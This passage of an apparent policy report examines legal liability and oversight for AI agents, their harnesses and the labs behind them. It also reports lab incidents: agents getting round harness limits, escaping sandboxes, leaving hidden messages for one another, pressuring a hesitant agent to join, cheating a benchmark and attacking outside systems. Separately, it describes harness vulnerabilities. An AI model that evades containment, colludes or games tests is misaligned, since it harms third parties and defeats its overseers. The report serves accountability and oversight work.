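Suppose 1,000 shops use the same harness, and each has a 1% chance a year of an accidental deletion that costs €50,000. Their combined expected loss is €500,000 a year. The harness builder could spend €20,000 on a warning that shows how many records a command will delete. If this prevents half of the losses, it saves €250,000 in the first year. But if the shops bear all the losses, the builder pays for the warning and gains only the extra sales or goodwill it brings. If the builder had to pay for all the losses instead, the shops would have less reason to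 keep good backups.

Dividing liability by control suits agents better than giving it all to one party, but a court would need evidence of what the model proposed, what the harness checked and which permissions the shop had set. If the harness kept no log, the companies could dispute these facts for years.

Reed and colleagues prefer to keep the business that uses the agent mainly responsible, at least in regulated fields such as finance. Developers and builders would share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft, which supplies AI to such businesses, funded the research and would probably welcome the first part of the proposal more than the second. The proposal does have the practical advantage that an injured customer would know whom to approach first.

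### The shop under the EU AI Act

Suppose the shop is in the EU. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's rules for models and systems cover them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on another company's model is regulated as two things, a model and a system, which can have different providers.

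| Role under the Act | Who has it in the shop's case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The lab | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Provider of the system | The harness builder | Make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. For high-risk systems, also manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight |
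| Deployer | The shop | For high-risk systems, follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works |

A harness builder becomes a system provider when it supplies an agent under its own name, even if it trained no part of the model. With a first-party harness, the lab is the provider of both the model and the system. A company that writes its own harness and puts it to work is both the system provider and the deployer. A builder doesn't become the provider of the underlying model just by writing instructions for it. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a company becomes a model provider when it retrains a model using more than a third of the original training computation.

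Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that deletes old customer records would not normally count as one. Nannini and colleagues list a similar case, a customer-service agent that looks up and changes orders. That agent must comply with the Act's transparency rules and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but it becomes high-risk only if it contributes to decisions about credit or insurance.

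A new use can change an agent's classification even if the software stays the same. The AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that a company connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The shop could similarly let its agent assess which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Under Article 25 of the Act, the shop would then become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the system's purpose.

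The original builder would have to supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give the shop access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the builder has no such duties if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A small shop could therefore take on a provider's obligations and get little help in meeting them.

Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 may make it harder for a builder to avoid its own obligations through its terms of service. If a builder's materials show that a high-risk use of a system with many possible purposes is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, forbidding that use in the terms of service would not be enough to keep the system out of the high-risk category. The builder would have to exclude such uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms.

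The Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on that date too, but the EU delayed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Older guides to the Act often give the wrong dates. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the original date for the high-risk duties.

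Once those rules apply, an independent builder will depend heavily on the lab that supplies its model. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The lab could cause such drift by updating the model, even if the builder's own code stays the same.

The requirement for human oversight is also easier to state than to meet. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers often call for oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. A shop assistant who approves a deletion without seeing how many records it affects would satisfy a loosely worded requirement but prevent few mistaken deletions.

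Who owns the harness also affects which regulator is in charge. Article 75 lets the EU's AI Office supervise systems whose provider also developed the model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the recent amendments expanded the office's enforcement role. The AI Office should therefore be the main supervisor for agents such as Codex and Claude Code. National authorities supervise most agents from independent builders, and may have to ask the AI Office for information about the model.

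Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that either level has enough specialists. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, who had many tasks besides agents. Individuals have no right to sue under the Act, so enforcement rests almost entirely with these authorities.

The Act also has a gap for companies that make the tools an agent uses, which are often neither model providers nor system providers. In the PocketOS case, Railway may therefore have had no duty under the Act to make deletion harder, although it was the company best placed to do so.

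### Compensation for the lost records

The shop's customers have a more direct claim under the GDPR. The shop decides why and how to use their data, so it must protect the data and be able to restore them after an accident. If it kept no usable backup, a customer who suffered damage could claim compensation from the shop. The shop could then try to recover the money from the harness builder or host under its contract with them. A company that processes the records on the shop's behalf also has its own duties. A developer whose open-weight model runs on the shop's computer would normally have no such duties, because it receives no records.

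The revised Product Liability Directive offers another route. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive extends strict liability to makers of software and defective components.

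This could help with the problem of many hands. Suppose an agent deletes somebody's family photographs because of a defect in its model. The owner could claim the full loss from the harness builder, which made the finished product, or from the lab, if the model counts as a component. The companies would have to divide the loss between themselves. Neither could use its terms of service to exclude the owner's claim.

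The shop would gain much less, because only individuals can claim under the directive and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The deleted customer table is business data, so the shop would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary national law. The directive also excludes free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Someone who installs such a harness at home may be unable to claim against its maker for a defect.

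Proving that the model was the defective part could be difficult in any country. Wang and colleagues discuss the American "component parts doctrine", under which the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it. This works well for a tyre or a brake, which a court can examine separately, but it is harder to separate a model from the instructions and tools that shaped its behaviour. For example, it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4.6 was defective because it proposed the deletion, or Cursor's harness was defective because it passed the proposal on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures at each layer of an agent.

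### American law and proposals

California's and New York's laws on the most capable AI models apply mainly to the companies that develop them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach.

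A company that writes a harness and buys access to Claude or GPT doesn't train a model on that scale, so neither law would normally apply to it. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because regulators don't have to predict the purpose of every system. Its weakness is that a small company can build a highly capable and badly protected agent on another company's model.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach an independent harness builder? |
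|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Only if the builder also trains a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Only if the builder also develops a frontier model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, unless the builder belongs to a company that signed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Its liability rule is for model developers |

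The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names the six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. These commitments are voluntary, so they give the shop no right to compensation. None of the six is an independent harness builder, though SpaceX owns Cursor.

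The SAFE AI Act would go much further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That could give the rental businesses in the PocketOS case a claim against Anthropic, depending on how the final text defines "third party" and "unintended action". Congress hasn't passed the bill, and even if it does, most of the measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

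Such a rule would spare victims from having to work out which company's software had failed. It might also change how labs treat outside builders. A lab that had to pay for an agent's mistakes would want to know whether the harness has approval steps and limits access. It could demand this information from builders, charge riskier builders more, or steer customers towards its own harness. These measures could improve weak products, but could also hurt small builders whose products are safe.

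States can also use older laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which are not specific to AI. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. California still has to prove these allegations.

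*Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case as a test of whether existing laws, applied after the harm, can deal with agents. OpenAI developed the models and ran the test environment, so California can direct its case at a single company, which makes the test relatively easy in one respect. A suit over a third-party agent would first require separating the lab's part from the harness builder's.

### Who has to report an incident

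Reporting an incident doesn't compensate anyone, but it can warn others who use the same software. Several laws require it, with different triggers:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The business responsible for the data | A loss or leak of personal data that could put people at risk | Normally 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system provider | A serious incident, such as grave harm to health or property | Normally 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply |
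| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model provider | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's frontier AI law | The frontier model developer | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | The large frontier model developer | A safety incident | 72 hours |

If the shop's agent deletes the customer table, the GDPR is the only law on this list that is likely to require a report, and the shop would have to file it. The agent isn't high-risk, and the loss is far too small for the American laws, which concern catastrophic risks. California's law, for example, covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

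Nothing in the table requires the shop to tell the harness builder or the lab. The data protection authority would learn that some records had disappeared, but the company that could correct the approval rule might not. Another shop could then lose its records in the same way.

Harness builders have a reporting duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This duty could apply if a company sells a harness for installation and it has a flaw like OpenClaw's one-click vulnerability. The Act has lighter duties for organisations that look after open-source projects. It wouldn't help in a case like PocketOS, where an agent with valid access made a bad decision and no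 attacker was involved.

### Usage policies as contracts

The labs' usage policies fill some of the gaps in the law. Anyone who buys access to a lab's model agrees to these policies, so they work as a contract between the lab and the harness builder. The builder's own terms can then pass similar duties to the shop.

Some of these duties protect the public. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, covers products that give consumers advice in sensitive fields such as law and healthcare. A qualified professional must review the advice before the consumer receives it, and the product must disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI relies on builders to send safety identifiers and keep out users it has blocked. Builders can do these jobs better than the lab because they know their users and control what those users see.

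Contracts can also shift duties to a party poorly equipped to carry them out. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections. Business platforms also tend to make their customers responsible for telling people that they are dealing with AI. A shop that uses such a platform may therefore have agreed to supervise an agent whose model and harness it can't inspect.

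A lab can enforce its policy quickly, without going to court, by suspending the builder's account. This works best against misuse that appears in the text of requests. It works much less well against a harness that fails to protect its users, because a request doesn't show whether the harness asked for approval before it ran a command. A lab that requires human review therefore has to trust the builder unless it also inspects the builder's product or logs.

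Suspension is also a blunt penalty because it cuts off every shop that uses the harness, and the lab loses a paying customer. A lab may be willing to suspend a small builder that ignores warnings but much less willing to suspend one of its largest customers.

With a downloaded open-weight model, the lab has no account to suspend, so it would have to enforce its licence in court.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a contract can divide losses between a provider and a deployer, but doesn't settle what they owe the person harmed. Even a business with a contract may recover little, because suppliers of software and AI services commonly limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a shop that had paid €600 for its agent over that year and lost €50,000 could claim at most €600 from the builder.

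A company cannot use contracts to avoid every legal duty. The AI Act requires system providers to design an agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, regardless of what a platform's terms require of its customers.

Better contracts could still make responsibility clearer before anything goes wrong. A lab could promise to warn builders before it changes a model, and a builder could promise to keep logs and report serious failures within a day. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms for companies that supply parts of high-risk systems, though they doubt this will produce enough cooperation. A large builder may be able to negotiate such promises, but a small one usually has to accept the lab's standard terms, and the shop has to accept the builder's.

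## Weaknesses of control by the labs

A lab that owns an agent's model, harness and logs has most of what it needs to oversee the agent, but may still oversee it badly. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered that agents they were running had interfered with other people's systems. Critics also argue that labs restrict outside harnesses for commercial reasons, that a flaw in one popular harness endangers everyone who uses it, and that labs shouldn't be the only judges of their own agents.

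### Anthropic's agents on real websites

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. The tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who later found it in the site's records.

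*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the form. The tip seems to have done little harm, but a simple rule in the harness could have prevented it by letting an agent that practises on strangers' websites read pages but not submit anything.

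Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. Those limits were part of the harness, so Anthropic's control of the harness didn't guarantee that they would work.

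Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It is changing its training to make this less likely, and has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

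Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

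The misleading instructions explain only part of Claude's behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. In Anthropic's favour, Claude never tried to hide its actions, and in some cases it tried to stop the exercise.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

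OpenAI's incident in July 2026 was much larger. The company was using a difficult benchmark, ExploitGym, to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The agents worked in sandboxes without general internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's internal network. Artifactory itself could reach the internet to download packages. The agents discovered how to make it send other requests for them, and how to leave messages in it for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

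| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet through Artifactory |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages, but agents soon found a new way to leave them |
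| 10–12 July | Agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, ran commands on the company's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI led the company to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

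The agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the benchmark also checked how an agent got its answer, so they continued attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

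Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The models' training gave some protection, but other agents could undo it.

OpenAI had the means to notice all this much sooner. It had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. The team that saw warning signs in late May didn't handle the July outage, and the leaders of the outage response didn't know how significant the messages were. The alert that exposed the attack came 54 days after the first forbidden internet connection.

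OpenAI had also not used its production harness. In an evaluation it built afterwards, running models with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that a good first-party harness can make a model safer. It also means OpenAI already had a safeguard that would probably have helped.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that the safeguards on its products would have detected the attack. Both claims are plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made these judgements after studying the attack, and it had used what it learned to improve the monitor for its investigation.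 A monitor could do worse against an attack nobody has seen before.

Accounts also differ on who discovered the connection. OpenAI credits its own alert, but California alleges otherwise in its lawsuit. In both accounts, Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI understood that its agents were responsible.

### Pauses and new containment measures

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

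These measures didn't end the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that another research model gained limited internet access, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This second pause began less than four weeks after the large run restarted. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

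In October, the evaluation group METR also reported gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks such actions before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

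The labs can reasonably reply that these incidents happened in tests and internal work, often with safeguards turned off because a lab can't measure how dangerous a model is if other software keeps stopping it. The incidents don't show that Codex or Claude Code fails in the same way for customers. The labs also published the incidents, and could reconstruct them because they had kept records. An independent builder that kept no transcripts might never find out about a similar case, so a count of known incidents would make labs look worse than careless builders.

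A test without safeguards needs stronger containment than ordinary use, and containment failed at both companies. Complete ownership let each lab inspect what its agents were doing, but someone still had to turn on the monitor, read the warning and have the authority to stop the run.

### Anthropic's subscription change

A lab that owns a harness and sells its model to rival harnesses can use prices and access rules to favour its own product.

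The restriction on OpenClaw that prompted Hugging Face's guide to switching models took effect on 4 April 2026. Until then, subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans could use Claude in OpenClaw within their plan's usage limits for a fixed monthly fee. After that date, they had to pay for this use separately. Anthropic planned to extend the change to all third-party harnesses over the following weeks.

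Anthropic's stated reason was capacity, not safety. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers who used its own products and its API. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, whose author received the email to subscribers, reports that it gave the same reason.

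The Decoder (2026) argues that a flat monthly price doesn't work for agents that run nonstop. The plans already had usage limits, so the problem was presumably that an agent working all day uses allowances that most people leave partly unused. Anthropic gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, but some faced much higher costs after that. The Forrester author's assistant would have cost $25 to $50 a day.

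OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers (The Next Web, 2026). He and Dave Morin, an OpenClaw board member, had tried to persuade Anthropic to change its mind, but according to TechYes' *Anthropic openclaw claude subscription ban* (2026), they only delayed the change by a week. TechYes also suggests that Anthropic may have wanted subscribers to use its own tools, such as Claude Cowork. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, so by then both sides had a commercial interest.

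The capacity explanation is believable, and it fits the details of the change. If Anthropic had considered OpenClaw too dangerous for Claude, it would have made little sense to allow the same use for a higher price. A safety rule would also have distinguished carefully built harnesses from careless ones, whereas this change was meant to cover them all. But the conflict of interest remains, because when capacity ran short, Anthropic chose to protect subscribers who used its own harness.

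The decision could still have affected safety. Subscribers who switched to Claude Code may have ended up with a safer agent, given its test results. But Anthropic no longer monitored the activity of those who moved to open-weight models. The overall effect depends on how many people made each choice and what they used their agents for.

A lab's safety and commercial motives are harder to separate when it cites safety, as OpenAI did when it released new models in Codex first. Outsiders can still check whether a restriction depends on the risk a harness poses. A lab worried about unsafe harnesses could publish its requirements and give the same access to any outside builder that meets them. If it restricts all competitors regardless of how safely their products perform, the safety explanation is much less convincing.

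### Flaws that every user shares

If thousands of organisations use the same harness, they all share its faults. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, February 2026) describes critical flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code.

Programmers often download other people's projects and open them in a coding tool. Claude Code read configuration files inside these projects, where an attacker could plant harmful settings. Some settings, called hooks, run commands automatically. Others connect the agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. An attacker could abuse these settings to run commands on the programmer's computer. The attacker could also redirect Claude Code's requests to steal the API key sent with them.

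One of the flaws has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2026). Check Point explains that some of the harm could happen before the user had agreed to anything, so reading approval prompts carefully wouldn't have prevented it. A stolen key could also affect colleagues who had never opened the project, because in a shared workspace the thief could read, change or delete the whole team's files and run up charges.

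Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaws to Anthropic and worked with its security team. Their findings don't show that Claude Code is less secure than its competitors. OpenClaw, which doesn't belong to a lab, had a one-click flaw that was about as serious. The number of people at risk from a flaw depends on how many use the harness, whoever owns it.

Concentration leads to fewer but much larger incidents. Suppose 1,000 shops use one harness, which has a 2% chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers into all of them. The expected damage is 20 shops a year. If ten harnesses serve 100 shops each and have the same 2% chance, the expected damage is still 20, but there is about an 18% chance that at least one harness fails in a given year and almost no chance that all ten do.

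A large lab may also be able to afford better security. If its security team halved the chance of a flaw to 1%, the expected damage from the single harness would fall to ten shops a year. A customer might prefer that harness, while a government worried about every shop failing on the same day might prefer ten separate ones. Having ten harnesses also helps less if they share a model or software package, because one fault could then affect them all.

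OpenAI's incident involved such a hidden dependency. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but many of these relied on the same Artifactory service. Once one agent found a way through it, the others could learn the method from its messages. Anthropic's four incidents also had a common source, since the same outside partner had built all the tests.

When a lab controls the harness, customers depend on one company for the model, the harness and their account. When Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, customers who relied on it in Claude Code could do little except use an older Claude model or change harnesses. A third-party harness may let customers switch to another lab's model and keep the same tools and approval rules. Its builder can also have one lab's model review the actions of another lab's model, which could help if models from the same family tend to overlook the same dangers.

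The labs' best reply is that central control also makes repairs faster, at least when the harness runs on their own servers, because a lab can fix a flaw once, while ten separate builders would each have to fix it themselves.

### Why labs need outside checks

When a lab builds an agent, monitors it and investigates its failures, the public mostly has to rely on the lab's account. The lab may leave out embarrassing facts or make honest mistakes that nobody else can notice.

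Anthropic's first search for its own incidents missed one. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. To publish quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some, including a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August only because it was gathering transcripts for METR.

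Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic was using its own model to look for misbehaviour by its own models. Preparing for an outside investigation improved the result before METR had reported anything.

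Different outsiders can check different things:

| Who checks | What they can find out | What access they need |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor | Whether the lab's monitors were running and whether staff acted on warnings | Transcripts, monitoring records, alerts and interviews with staff |
| A government tester | What the model can do, and what it tries to do, in difficult tests | The model with and without safeguards, and a securely isolated network |
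| A security researcher | Whether the harness has flaws that attackers could exploit | The harness, and permission to test it and report the results |
| A customer with its own monitoring | What the agent did on the customer's systems | Logs that the agent can't alter |

### Outside auditors

An auditor could have found several of OpenAI's failures without examining the model. The auditor would have needed a list of current evaluations, a record of which ones had monitors, and the history of the warnings from late May, and could have asked why some evaluations weren't on the monitoring list and who was responsible for following up the warnings.

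Interviews matter because records don't always show what people knew. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic provided transcripts and allowed staff to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated OpenAI's incident and published a separate report on the same day as OpenAI's own. Separate publication matters because a lab that could edit the findings would still control what the public learned.

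More of these investigations may follow. Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have an agreed standard.

Hiring an auditor by a deadline also doesn't guarantee a good audit. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, who may worry about losing the contract after a harsh report. An audit would be more credible if the auditor could choose which runs to examine and publish its main findings without the lab's approval. Giving auditors access to internal tests should be fairly easy, because the transcripts needn't contain customers' private data. Auditing customers' sessions would be harder, especially where the lab has agreed not to keep records of them.

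### Government testers

Government testers can run tests that a lab hasn't thought of or doesn't want to publish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

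The incident revealed a serious weakness in the model, but it was also a failure by the testers. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice in cyber tests at the time, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. AISI published a report on the incident in August and no longer enables internet access by default. An outside tester therefore needs containment at least as good as the lab's and someone to check its work.

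Testing the model alone also isn't enough to judge an agent. The hundredfold difference in OpenAI's evaluation suggests that a model could look dangerous in a bare test and be much safer in the product that people use. A harness can also make a model less safe, as it did in the experiments with scientific agents. Ideally, government testers would receive the finished product as well as the model, and repeat their tests after major changes to either.

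### Customer-run monitoring and open protocols

A customer can check what an agent does on the customer's systems, even though it can't find out whether the lab has monitored its own internal tests. A shop, for example, can have its database record every deletion and keep a copy of that log on a separate computer. It can do this without the lab's permission or access to the model's reasoning. If the lab's account of an incident differs from the log, the shop has its own evidence.

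The shop would still struggle to explain why the agent deleted the records, since the lab may hold the only full copy of the reasoning. The labs' newer zero-retention systems help only partly, because the labs still design the classifiers and so decide what counts as suspicious. A customer that wants an independent opinion would have to run another monitor on the same records.

Open protocols can make this easier. If an agent reaches its tools through a published standard such as MCP, the customer can put its own program between the agent and the tools. The shop's program could refuse any deletion that affects more than 100 customers and record the attempt. Because the format is public, the same program could still work if the shop switched from Claude Code to another harness.

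This only covers actions that go through the protocol. A coding agent that can run commands may be able to reach the database another way, so the shop would also have to make its program the only route and keep the database password away from the agent. Connections can also create risks. MCP settings were among those that attackers could abuse in Claude Code. An open protocol lets outsiders see the format of an agent's requests and build their own checks, but whoever configures the connection still has to secure it.
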